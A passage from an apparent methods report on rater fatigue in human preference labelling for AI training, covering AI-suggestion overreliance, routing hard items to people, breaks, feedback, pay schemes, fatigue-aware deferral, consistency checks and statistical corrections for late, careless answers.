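The suggestions roughly doubled workers' agreement with GPT-4, but workers took longer, perhaps partly because they were also asked how helpful the suggestions were. They nevertheless felt more confident in their answers.

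Carelessness doesn't fully explain the result, since workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without. GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out themes the workers had missed. The task is subjective, so nobody can say which set of labels is right, but the two sets lead to different conclusions. Workers with suggestions found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those without found only four.

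Labels that people make after seeing a model's suggestions are also a poor test of that model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against workers' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against labels made without its suggestions and 0.79 against labels made with them.

Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered. Routed accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent when the people who judged the 280 hard sentences saw this evidence. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then the more leading kinds of help did harm. A team that routes hard questions to people should therefore hide the model's answer until they have given their own, because they may otherwise just repeat it.

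### Human minutes before and after routing

Suppose a project has 1,000 comparisons, of which 200 are hard. A hard comparison takes a rater eight minutes and any other takes three, so the average is four. The team sends only the hard ones to people and has a model answer the other 800, so the questions left for people take twice as long as the old average. People also check 40 of the model's 800 answers.

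| | Before routing | After routing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 200 × 8 = 1,600 minutes | 200 × 8 = 1,600 minutes |
| Other comparisons | 800 × 3 = 2,400 minutes | 40 × 3 = 120 minutes |
| Total | 4,000 minutes | 1,720 minutes |
| Average per comparison | 4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Hard share of the rater's work, by number | 20% | 83% |

The number of human answers falls by 76 per cent, but the time falls by only 57 per cent. The calculation also assumes that hard comparisons take no longer when there are no easier ones in between. If they took ten minutes each, the total would be 2,120 minutes and the saving 47 per cent.

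Whether raters end up less tired depends on how the team uses the time it saves. If it kept all ten raters, each would work just under three hours instead of 6.7 and judge the same 20 hard comparisons as before. If it kept only four, the total wage bill would fall by more than half, but each rater would work 7.2 hours, slightly longer than before, and judge 50 hard comparisons instead of 20.

A team can lessen this by mixing more of the easier comparisons back in. Adding 160, so that each rater sees equal numbers of hard and easy ones, would take another 480 minutes and bring the total to 2,200 minutes, still 45 per cent less than the original 4,000. The extra answers would also give the team five times as many checks on the AI rater.

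## Breaks, session limits and sharing the work among people

A team must decide how long each person works, when they rest, how to pay them and who gets the next item, however it divides the questions between people and an AI rater. Most experiments on these choices come from other kinds of work, and some of the newest methods have been tested only on simulated people.

### Breaks and changes of task

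The main theories all imply that breaks should help, and short pauses have helped in some studies, but the Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after their breaks. A break may do little for people who aren't very tired.

Pauses of a few seconds don't seem to be enough to stop performance from declining. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had students watch a screen on which a character flashed for 40 milliseconds about once a second. The students pressed the space bar for a zero and ignored the letter D and its mirror image. They got a ten-second pause after each block of about a minute and a half. Students who got only the pause, with no feedback, still became clearly worse within nine minutes. The experiment can't show whether the pauses slowed the decline, because every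 student had them.

In research on crowd work, Rzeszotarski and colleagues studied micro-breaks in 2013, and Dai and colleagues studied micro-diversions, which are short distractions from the task, in 2015. Crowd workers can leave whenever they like, so an interruption may be worthwhile if it keeps them working longer, even if their answers don't improve. A rater on a fixed shift will stay anyway, so a break is worthwhile only if it improves her answers.

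A break doesn't have to improve a rater's answers much to be worthwhile. Suppose she guesses on 20 per cent of close comparisons over an hour. The information in her answers falls roughly with the square of the share she gives attentively, so she provides 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the information she would with full attention. A five-minute break reduces the number of answers by 8 per cent. It makes up for this loss if it raises the attentive share to about 84 per cent, cutting the guesses from 20 to 16 per cent. If she falls back on a habit instead of guessing, a break that restores her attention is worth more, because extra answers would only repeat the bias.

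Switching tasks should relieve monotony, but it takes extra time if the rater has to learn new instructions. Mixing topics at random within a session gives her some variety without new instructions to learn.

### Telling people how they are doing

Robison and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to test feedback. In the first experiment, half the students used the ten-second pause to see their accuracy for the block they had just finished, while the others saw only a countdown. The table shows how much the students' ability to tell zeros from other characters changed between the first and last blocks, in standard deviations of the individual changes.

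| Experiment | Students | Length | Change without scores | Change with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | 9 minutes | −0.60 | About 0 |
| 2 | 99 | 18 minutes | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 281 | 18 minutes | Fell | Fell, with no clear difference |

The result of the first experiment looks better than it is, because the students who saw scores improved after seeing the first one. Both groups got worse from the second block to the fifth, by 0.27 for students who saw scores and 0.50 for those who didn't.

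The third experiment was meant to find out why feedback works, but it found no benefit. It was run at Notre Dame, which admits about 12 per cent of applicants, while the first two were run at universities that admit most of theirs. The Notre Dame students had scored much higher on tests of reasoning. When Robison and colleagues added these scores to the analysis, they found that feedback had helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the universities may have differed in other ways too. Still, a project that hires specialists should probably expect less from feedback than the first two experiments suggest.

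Preference comparisons also have no answer key to score against. A team could show raters how often they agree with their colleagues, but that would encourage them to hide differences of opinion the project may want to record. Asking raters to judge their own work is safer. Robison and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the performance of people who did this declined less, much as it did for people who received objective feedback. Every half hour, a rater could take a few seconds to note how many of the replies she had read in full.

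### Paying for careful answers

Robison and colleagues also cite several studies in which rewards for good performance helped people stay attentive. To use such rewards, a rating project needs some measure of how careful a rater has been.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse two such measures. In their model, a rater attends to a share η of the comparisons and answers the others at random. This is the inattention formula with η = 1 − ε and b = 0.5. The company can compare some of her answers with an expert's, or it can give her some comparisons twice and see whether her answers match. In either case:

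chance of a match = (1 + cη) / 2

The value of c measures how much one check reveals about her attention. For an expert check, it is the average of 4(p − 0.5)(pₑ − 0.5), where p and pₑ are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert pick the first option. If both are 0.7, c is only 0.16, because careful people often disagree about such a pair. For repeated comparisons, c depends on how often a careful rater repeats her answer, and is 0.8 if she does so 90 per cent of the time.

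| Check | Match rate if careful on every item | Match rate if careful on 80% | Checks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 58% | 56.4% | About 3,700 |
| Rater's own earlier answer | 90% | 82% | About 90 |

The last column gives the number of checks at which the margin of error equals the difference. An expert who used more than simple agreement could need fewer checks. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of the four preference datasets they examined. They consider that impractical for a rater who gives 1,000 answers a week.

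The model treats every inattentive answer as a coin flip, which leaves out a weakness of repeats. A rater who always picks the longer reply without reading will match her earlier answer every time, so she will pass the check and receive full pay.

Liu and colleagues then compare a bonus scheme, which pays a fixed extra sum if enough answers match, with a linear scheme, which pays in proportion to the share that match. They measure how far each falls short of an ideal in which the company can see the rater's attention directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the linear scheme. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44 per cent of its original size with a bonus and to 25 per cent with linear pay. A bonus gives a rater a strong reason to try harder only when she is near the threshold, while linear pay rewards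 every improvement.

These results assume that raters dislike uncertain pay and that each further gain in attention takes at least as much effort as the last. If raters cared only about their average pay, the linear scheme would reach the ideal with any number of checks. Liu and colleagues also assume that a rater picks one level of attention and keeps it for the whole job, so their model leaves out fatigue. Someone who attends to 95 per cent of comparisons in the first hour and 65 per cent in the second would earn about the same as someone who attends to 80 per cent throughout. A team that wanted to reward care late in the day would have to do more of its checks then.

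They worked with theory and existing preference data, and did not test the schemes by paying raters. In Hata and colleagues' crowd experiment, the accuracy requirement changed who did the work more than how carefully each person did it, and pay may have the same effect.

### Deciding between a person and a model

In the routing methods described earlier, a hard question goes to a person however many she has already answered. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add her workload to the decision. Learning to defer means training a program to choose, for each item, whether a model answers or a person does. Their version, FALCON, classifies images and assumes that the person's accuracy changes with n, the number of images she has judged:

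- up to the peak: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n at the peak)²
- after the peak: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

The first line is a warm-up, in which she improves with practice. The second is an S-shaped decline towards a floor, where m is the halfway point and k sets the steepness. Suppose she starts at 85 per cent, peaks at 90 per cent on question 15 and declines towards 65 per cent, with m = 120 and k = 0.05. These values are in the ranges that Zhang and colleagues used for two of their image collections, applied to a session of 300 questions.

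| Question | 1 | 15 | 60 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 78% | 65% |

Now suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of classifying a difficult image correctly. Passing the image to her raises that chance to 90 per cent at question 20, but only to 65 per cent at question 200. If the model has an 88 per cent chance of classifying an easy image correctly, passing it to her while she is fresh would add two percentage points, and judging it would tire her a little for the questions that follow.

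Zhang and colleagues train FALCON by reinforcement learning to get as many right answers as possible over the whole session, so it can learn to save her for the images where she helps most. A program that compared only the two current accuracies would give her both images at question 20. The team limits the share of images she judges and gives FALCON a running count of how many she has done. FALCON trains on many simulated people with different curves, so it doesn't have to fit a curve to each new person.

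Zhang and colleagues scored the methods by accuracy averaged over different splits of the work between person and model. FALCON scored 74.0 on a collection with 100 kinds of image, against 71.0 for the best method that ignored fatigue. On three other collections, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When all the methods were trained on the fatigue pattern used in testing, FALCON led by 0.8 points if people stayed accurate, 3.8 if they tired normally and 5.0 if they tired rapidly.

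All the people in these tests were simulated, even in what Zhang and colleagues call a real-world study. For that study, they took a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 mammograms, and gave their simulated people a similar decline.

The curve also simplifies how people tire. In the simulation, hard images add no more fatigue than easy ones, and nobody recovers until the session ends, so FALCON can't calculate when to offer a break. The curve's peak and halfway point are fractions of the session's length, so a simulated person tires after fewer questions in a shorter session. A real person's tiredness at question 50 presumably doesn't depend on how many questions are left.

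### Choosing among several people

FALCON uses one person, but the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a recommender that picks one of 30 people for each item. The recommender ranks them by past accuracy on similar items, current mood and recent workload.

Mortágua's labellers are also simulated. Mortágua found no measurements of how fatigue affects labelling and assumed that accuracy drops by 2 or 4 per cent after 50 labels, and again after every 20 more. Only labels from the current and previous parts of the working day count. In the simulation, each point of mood on a ten-point scale also changes accuracy by 6 per cent.

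The recommender produced 36.78 per cent more correct labels than choosing people by past accuracy alone when the fatigue effect was smaller, and 42.34 per cent more when it was larger. The accuracy of models trained on the labels was only 2.49 and 3.65 per cent higher. Part of the gain in correct labels came from using mood. Adding fatigue to a version that already used mood produced 15.93 and 24.4 per cent more correct labels.

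Even those gains are probably too optimistic, because the recommender subtracts exactly the losses that the simulation imposes, which in practice it would have to estimate. FALCON had a harder test, on people whose curves it hadn't seen. The rule based on past accuracy was also a weak baseline, because it ignores workload and so can keep choosing the same few people. Anyone who gave all 204 labels in one part of the day would receive eight deductions. A simple daily limit per person might have achieved much of the improvement without measuring anyone's mood, but Mortágua didn't test one.

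### Two people or six

Suppose a team of six has 600 questions with right answers. It could give its best two people 300 each or give all six 100 each. Spreading the work avoids fatigue but brings in weaker people. If everyone follows the curve above, shifted up or down according to skill, average accuracy is 88.0 per cent over the first 100 questions and 74.8 per cent over 300. Mortágua assumes, again without supporting measurements, that people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 7 points, which would put the best two of six about 6.7 points above the team's average.

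| | Best two, 300 each | All six, 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy along the curve | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Gain from choosing the best people | 6.7 points | None |
| Expected accuracy | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Correct answers out of 600 | 489 | 528 |

In this example, avoiding fatigue matters more than choosing the best people. With a milder decline, towards 80 per cent instead of 65, the best two would do better, getting about 543 right compared with about 533 for the six. A team therefore needs to know how fast its people tire to tell which plan is better. It also needs to know who its best people are, because two chosen at random would bring no gain in skill.

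If the project can wait, the best two could each answer 100 questions a day for three days. If they recover overnight, as Zhang and colleagues assume, they would get about 568 right, more than under either of the other plans.

Raters making preference comparisons differ in taste as well as skill. Suppose individual raters typically differ from the average rater by 10 percentage points in how often they choose the more detailed reply. The average of two raters would then typically be about 7 points from the average of all raters, and the average of six about 4 points. Six raters would therefore be more representative than two, although the data would mix six standards instead of two. The team should assign questions to raters at random. If one rater judged all the medical questions and another all the coding questions, an apparent difference between the topics might only be a difference between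 the raters.

Using more people also takes more preparation. Half an hour of training each takes three hours in total for six people and one hour for two. Having everyone answer the same 20 questions, so that the team can compare their answers, adds 100 repeat answers with six people and 20 with two.

### Working conditions

Some evidence connects raters' conditions with the quality of their data, though little of it comes from rating tasks. Mortágua cites three studies in which clearer instructions were associated with better performance. In Robison and colleagues' experiments, students who felt more motivated were better at spotting zeros, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.43, but motivation may not have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases instead of the typical 50 or so, but one case can't show that the workload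 caused the error.

How raters are paid also affects whether a team can find out that they are tired. Mortágua suggests that raters could report their own mood and fatigue, or that a system could monitor signs such as pupil size and heart rate. But if the project pays per item and the system gives less work to raters who say they are tired, reporting fatigue costs them money. Paying for the whole shift, including breaks, removes that reason to hide fatigue. Per-item pay also leaves breaks unpaid, so raters may skip planned breaks.

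### A plan for two sessions

The plan below is for an experienced rater who compares long chatbot replies and needs about five minutes per comparison, including a written reason. It uses the shorter end of the 30 to 60 minutes suggested earlier.

| Time or choice | Plan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | Two practice comparisons, which the team discards | Experiment on related work: answers changed most after the first choice |
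| 10–40 minutes | Six comparisons, with topics and screen positions in random order | Random order: calculation. Session length: judgment from related work |
| 40–45 minutes | A break away from the screen | Experiments on other tasks, but none that sets this length |
| 45–75 minutes | Six more comparisons, two of them repeats from an earlier week | Theory and existing preference data |
| 75–77 minutes | The rater notes how carefully she read | Experiment on a detection task |
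| Pay | A fixed rate for the shift, including the break | Judgment |
| Next items | Another rater takes over | Calculation with an assumed fatigue curve |

The plan leaves out a bonus for consistency because two repeats a day are too few to judge an individual rater. At that rate, the team would need 45 working days to collect the 90 checks in the earlier example. It could repeat more comparisons, but two already take up a sixth of the rater's main work. In the meantime, the team can pool repeats across raters to see whether the two sessions are working for the group.

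## Detecting fatigue in the answers and correcting for it

Besides pooled repeats, a team can look for other signs that answers are getting worse, and several of these need no extra questions. All of them can change for reasons other than fatigue, and each misses some kinds of bad answer.

| Signal | Possible sign of fatigue | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | The rater contradicts her earlier answers more often | A habit she applies every time, such as picking the longer reply |
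| Items with known answers | She gets more of them wrong | Skimming, if the items are easy |
| Contradictory cycles | She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Any habit that ranks the options in a fixed order |
| Runs of identical labels | The runs get longer | Random clicking, which produces short runs |
| Response time | She speeds up or slows down | Careless answers given at her usual pace |
| Inter-annotator agreement (how often different people give an item the same label) | Raters agree with one another less | A habit they share, which makes them agree more |

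### Checks that tired people can pass

Items with known answers are the most direct check, but a tired person can still get easy ones right. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick examined labels that people had given to small photographs of things such as cats and trucks. Nine people passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers selected these nine because their accuracy fell, so the finding doesn't show how common such falls are. In a large group, a few people would do much worse in the second half by chance alone.

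For preference comparisons, a team can plant pairs in which one reply is plainly broken, for example because it answers a different question. These pairs catch raters who aren't reading at all, but not those who read only the first line of each reply.

The University of Illinois patent suggests treating a contradictory cycle as a sign of fatigue, then warning the user or discounting her results. But a single cycle is weak evidence. Suppose a rater picks the option she really prefers 90 per cent of the time, whatever the pair. If she compares three options in every combination, she will produce a cycle 9 per cent of the time. This rises to 19 per cent if her reliability falls to 74 per cent, and to only 25 per cent if she guesses every answer. A user can also produce a cycle while alert, by judging one pair on comfort and the next on looks.

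Nobody can read a thousand words in 20 seconds, so a team can safely flag an answer that fast. Slower answers are harder to interpret, because people speed up with practice as well as with fatigue.

In *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, Kunasegaran, Ismail and colleagues (2023) reviewed fatigue questionnaires alongside measures such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements, and concluded that no single measure is enough. Questionnaires that ask raters how tired they are depend on people being honest and judging their own state accurately, and they can't track changes from one moment to the next.

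### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, could compare several of these signals because they recorded the time of every label. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked through seven batches of 500. Each student labelled every tweet, and the software hid the other students' labels.

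The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their version treats every label as equally likely by chance. With five labels, it is:

kappa = (share of label pairs that match − 0.2) / 0.8

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. By this formula, the share of matching pairs fell from about 94 to 68 per cent. More than half of the drop came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the decline.

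The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during practice to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the rise was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is 1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares). In the finished dataset, about 42 per cent of tweets were neutral, 41 per cent negative and 15 per cent positive, which gives an average run of about 1.6 tweets. A batch with 60 per cent neutral, 30 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive tweets would give 1.85, even if the students considered every tweet carefully. To test for inattentive labelling, a team could shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled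 ones.

Speed did not track agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest change came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. Students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't.

The time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet had the strongest connection with agreement.

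| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

### Fatigue, deadlines, drift or talking

Fatigue within a session does not obviously explain the decline, because the students did the work between mid-March and late May and took more and longer rests in the later batches. They may still have grown tired of the job as a whole, which would fit the longer runs.

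Deadlines could have made the labellers careless. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignments at the end of a university quarter, and the seventh with preparations for the end of the semester. Deadlines also seem to have spread the work out. The average time between the first and last labels on a tweet was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh.

With that much time between labels, criterion drift could also reduce agreement. The students disagreed most often about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and their view of that boundary could easily shift over three weeks. But gradual drift doesn't explain the figures for shorter intervals. Kappa dropped from 0.98 to 0.80 once the labels were more than a minute apart, then stayed at 0.80 for intervals of up to a day. People's standards are unlikely to change that much within an hour and then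 hold steady until the next day.

Consultation would explain this pattern better. If one student takes 12 seconds per tweet and another takes 14, they will be a minute apart after 30 tweets. The students stayed within a minute of each other on 901 tweets, so they probably worked side by side and kept pace with each other. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. No direct evidence shows that they did, and Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the high agreement to a shared setting, similar energy levels and similar readings of borderline cases.

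Ending those joint sessions could account for most of the decline. If the students had labelled about 82 per cent of a batch within a minute of each other and the rest more than a day apart, the kappa values in the table would average 0.92. Kappa would be 0.65 if they had labelled the whole batch more than a day apart. Agreement could therefore have fallen by that much even if no student's labels got worse.

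Harder tweets might explain some of the rest. Kappa was nearly the same for short and long tweets, but length is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short ironic tweet can be harder to label than a long sincere one.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within about 48 hours, or label the same tweets together online. A shared deadline seems sensible. Joint sessions are riskier, because if the students agreed by consulting one another, their three labels reflect a single opinion, and kappa rises without the labels improving. The dataset has no independent correct answers, so it can't be used to check whether labels made around the same time were more accurate.

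Their advice to repeat a small, fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch is more useful, because it would show whether each student still gives the same answers. This would detect drift between batches but probably not fatigue, since the students would answer the repeats while fresh. A team that wants to detect fatigue should spread the repeats throughout the session.

### Twenty repeats or eighty

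Test–retest consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when a query is repeated. If a rater chooses the option she really prefers with probability r each time, and her slips are independent, then:

consistency = r² + (1 − r)²

The first term is the chance that both answers are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Suppose a rater's reliability falls from 90 per cent in the first block of a session to 74 per cent in the last.

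| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 74% |
| Both answers right | 81% | 55% |
| Both answers wrong | 1% | 7% |
| Test–retest consistency | 82% | 62% |
| Expected matches in 20 repeats | 16 | 12 |
| Expected matches in 80 repeats | 66 | 49 |

With 20 repeats in each block, the margin of error on the difference in consistency is about 27 percentage points, more than the 20-point fall the team is trying to detect. A standard significance test would detect the fall only about three times in ten. With 80 repeats per block, the margin shrinks to about 14 points, and the test would detect it more than eight times in ten.

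Both answers to a repeated query should come from the same part of the session. If the rater gave the first answer while fresh and the second while tired, the expected consistency would be 69 per cent, and the fall would be harder to detect.

Low consistency alone does not show that people are tired. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 surveys of 9,472 people, who mostly chose between two options such as political candidates. When people saw the same choice twice within moments, they gave the same answer only about 75 per cent of the time, and even highly attentive people made many errors. By the formula above, 75 per cent consistency corresponds to a reliability of about 85 per cent. A team therefore needs to compare late consistency with early consistency, not with 100 per cent.

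Some items are also poor choices for repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user says hello and a chatbot returns the greeting, so there was little to have a preference about. A team should repeat items that a rested person would plausibly have an opinion on.

It also helps to check the direction of the changes, because a changed standard would produce changes mostly in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how researchers use contrasts such as "rather than", two people labelled examples from papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each saw 80 hidden repeats, and they kept their original labels on 61 and 67 of them, respectively. One person changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like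 noise.

The other person did seem to change their standard between batches. They labelled 5.6 per cent of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session probably doesn't explain the change. The shift barely showed in the repeated items, where two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, because so few items received that label.

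### What the checks cost

Eighty repeats in each of two blocks make 160 extra answers. At ten seconds each, as for a quick choice between two pictures, they take 27 minutes. At four minutes each, as for long chatbot replies, they take almost 11 hours and would add to the fatigue they are meant to measure.

For long items, a team can pool repeats across raters. If 20 raters each answer four repeats per block, the team has its 80 per block, but it learns about the group and almost nothing about any one rater. The margin of error will also be somewhat wider if some raters are much more consistent than others.

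Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that she is less likely to remember her answer. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents per judgment. Repeating 5 per cent adds 500 judgments, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They say 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to estimate her consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. At 82 per cent consistency, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 17 points. That may be enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not someone whose answers get moderately worse in the afternoon.

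Each extra answer also gives the team some information about the repeated pair, but usually less than the reward model would learn about people's general preferences from a judgment of a new pair.

### When the last questions are the hardest

Even 80 repeats can be misleading if the questions change during the session. A program that uses active querying tends to present closer pairs as it learns, and an evolutionary search shows increasingly similar designs. In both cases, a rater will become less consistent even if they stay just as alert.

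Suppose a rater's choice consistency, β, stays at 1 all day. The options in early pairs differ by 1.5 points, so she picks the better one 82 per cent of the time and gives the same answer when a pair is repeated 70 per cent of the time. The options in late pairs differ by only 0.4 points, and the figures fall to 60 and 52 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the repeats would conclude that she was tired, when in fact the choices had become harder.

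Random order solves this problem where a team can use it, because early and late questions are then equally hard on average.

An interactive search can't shuffle its questions, but the program can mix in anchor items, fixed questions that don't depend on the search. Suppose a pilot has produced two sets of ten pairs, and the sets are about equally difficult. Half the users see the first set early and the second set late, and the other half see the sets in the opposite order. Combining the two groups cancels out any remaining difference in difficulty between the sets. If late answers to the anchors are still worse, the search can't be the reason.

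A program that uses active querying can get a similar check by choosing one question in ten at random from a fixed pool. Learning slows a little because the random questions are less informative than the ones the program would have chosen.

A changed answer to an anchor still doesn't show whether the user is tired or her taste has changed. If she preferred low stools on screen 2 and prefers tall ones on screen 15, her answers to anchors about height will change, mostly in the same direction. If she has become careless, they should change in both directions about equally.

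### Estimating reliability by position

Once a team knows how reliable answers are at each point in the session, it can adjust for the difference. Clayton and colleagues use a model in which a person has a preference but reports the opposite with probability τ, so her reliability is 1 − τ. If τ is the same for everyone and for every option, then:

observed share = τ + (1 − 2τ) × true share

true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

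Suppose 70 per cent of raters really prefer reply A to reply B, and reliability falls from 90 to 74 per cent as before.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share choosing A | 66% | 59.6% |
| Corrected share | 70% | 70% |
| Margin of error with 100 answers, before correction | 9 points | 10 points |
| Margin of error after correction | 12 points | 20 points |

The correction restores the true share on average, but doubles the margin of error in the last block. It can't recover information the raters didn't provide. The margins in the table also assume that the team knows τ exactly, but in practice it has to estimate τ from repeats. With a true consistency of 62 per cent and only 20 repeats, the observed consistency will be 50 per cent or lower about one time in five, and then the correction doesn't work.

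The projoint software package applies this kind of correction to choice surveys and needs only one repeated question per respondent. One is enough when a survey has many respondents, because the package pools their repeats. A single pooled figure doesn't show whether reliability changed during the session. To check for a change, a team could repeat an early question for half the respondents and a late question for the other half.

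If the questions are in random order, a team can also estimate β for each part of the session without repeating any questions, as Hess and colleagues did for choices between journeys. The team fits one set of scores to all the answers and lets β vary with a question's position in the session. This needs plenty of data and assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout.

Some people may tire after 15 questions and others not at all, so a curve fitted to the whole group can be wrong for everyone in it. Welz and Alfons (*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, 2023) look for a changepoint in each person's answers to a long questionnaire, where the answers become inconsistent or repetitive. The method was highly accurate in simulations, even when many respondents were careless. It works better for people who give up at some point than for people who decline gradually.

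Where a team can check some answers for accuracy, it can track changes in a person's reliability. Mou and colleagues train a program to decide whether a person or a model should answer, based partly on whether the person's last checked answer was right. Unlike a rule that counts questions, the program can respond when someone recovers after lunch. In tests with simulated people, it did better than a version that ignored time. Some of the simulated people followed accuracy curves from real people who had labelled small photographs. For preference comparisons, a team would have to use planted pairs or repeats instead.

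### Giving late answers less weight

A simpler correction is to keep every answer but give the late ones less weight. If answers are wrong at random, the information in each is roughly proportional to (2r − 1)², where r is the reliability. If reliability falls from 90 per cent for early answers to 74 per cent for late ones, this value falls from 0.64 to 0.23, so a late answer should get about 36 per cent of the weight of an early one. If the session has equal numbers of both, discarding the late ones would lose about a quarter of the information.

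Weighting alone doesn't remove the effect of the errors. In the example with replies A and B, counting all answers equally gives an average of 62.8 per cent for A. Giving each late answer 36 per cent of the weight of an early one raises this to 64.3 per cent, still well below the true 70. To get closer, the team would also have to correct for the swapped answers.

If topics are not in random order, weighting answers by position also changes how much each topic counts. For example, if medical questions come last, giving later answers less weight would also give medicine less weight.

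### Training that allows for mistakes

Developers can instead allow for careless answers when they train the reward model. The usual penalty for a comparison grows without limit as the model becomes more confident that the rater chose the worse reply. If the model scores the rejected reply ten points higher, the penalty is about 10. With the inattention formula and random clicks, it becomes:

penalty = −ln((1 − ε)σ(d) + ε/2)

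Here d is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, and ε is the assumed share of inattentive answers. With ε at 0.1, the penalty can't exceed about 3, so one careless click on an obvious pair can't change the scores very much. Researchers call this kind of loss noise-robust. Christiano and colleagues used the same 10 per cent throughout, but developers could raise ε as the rater gets further into the session. At an ε of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.4.

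This risks treating unusual opinions as mistakes. If one rater in 20 sincerely prefers a blunt reply that everyone else dislikes, her answers look like careless clicks, so they will have little effect on the training.

### Asking rested people again

A team can also have rested people relabel a random sample of late answers. Two rested people with the same preferences and 90 per cent reliability would agree 82 per cent of the time. A rested person would agree with a tired one, at 74 per cent reliability, 69 per cent of the time. People also differ in taste, so real agreement would be lower in both cases. The team should therefore relabel some early answers too, and compare the two agreement rates. The team would need about 175 answers of each kind to detect a gap of this size four times in five.

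If relabelling a sample of the late answers shows that they are much worse, the team has to either replace all the late answers or use the sample to estimate a correction. Replacing only the sampled answers would leave the rest uncorrected.

### Why a shared habit survives these corrections

If tired raters all stop reading and pick the longer reply, their repeated answers will match, they will produce no contradictory cycles, and they will agree with one another perfectly. Their reliability, calculated from consistency, will then be 100 per cent. A team that weighted answers by consistency would give these answers more weight than those the same raters gave while they were still reading.

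Noise-robust training doesn't help either, because it assumes that careless answers are split evenly between the two options. When most answers favour the longer reply, the training fits the majority and treats the few careful answers as noise. Relabelling can reveal this habit of choosing the longer reply if the new raters don't share it, but not if they come from the same shift and are just as tired.

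A team can test for a habit, such as picking the longer reply, without asking extra questions. If pairs appear in random order, it could compare how often raters pick the longer reply early and late in the session. About 390 answers from each part would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest reconstructing sessions from timestamps where no better records exist, and checking whether sudden changes in the answers coincide with new instructions or a new version of the model. If a whole group starts preferring long replies on the day the instructions change, tiredness is probably not the reason.

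If raters favour long replies more as they tire, the team can correct for this by adding a length effect to the Bradley–Terry formula, letting it vary with a question's position in the session, and then setting it to its early value throughout. This keeps any preference for long replies that raters had when fresh, which may be sincere. The method works only for habits the team has thought to look for, and it can't detect one that was there from the first question.

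### Whose views remain after filtering

Some teams remove inconsistent raters altogether. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases.

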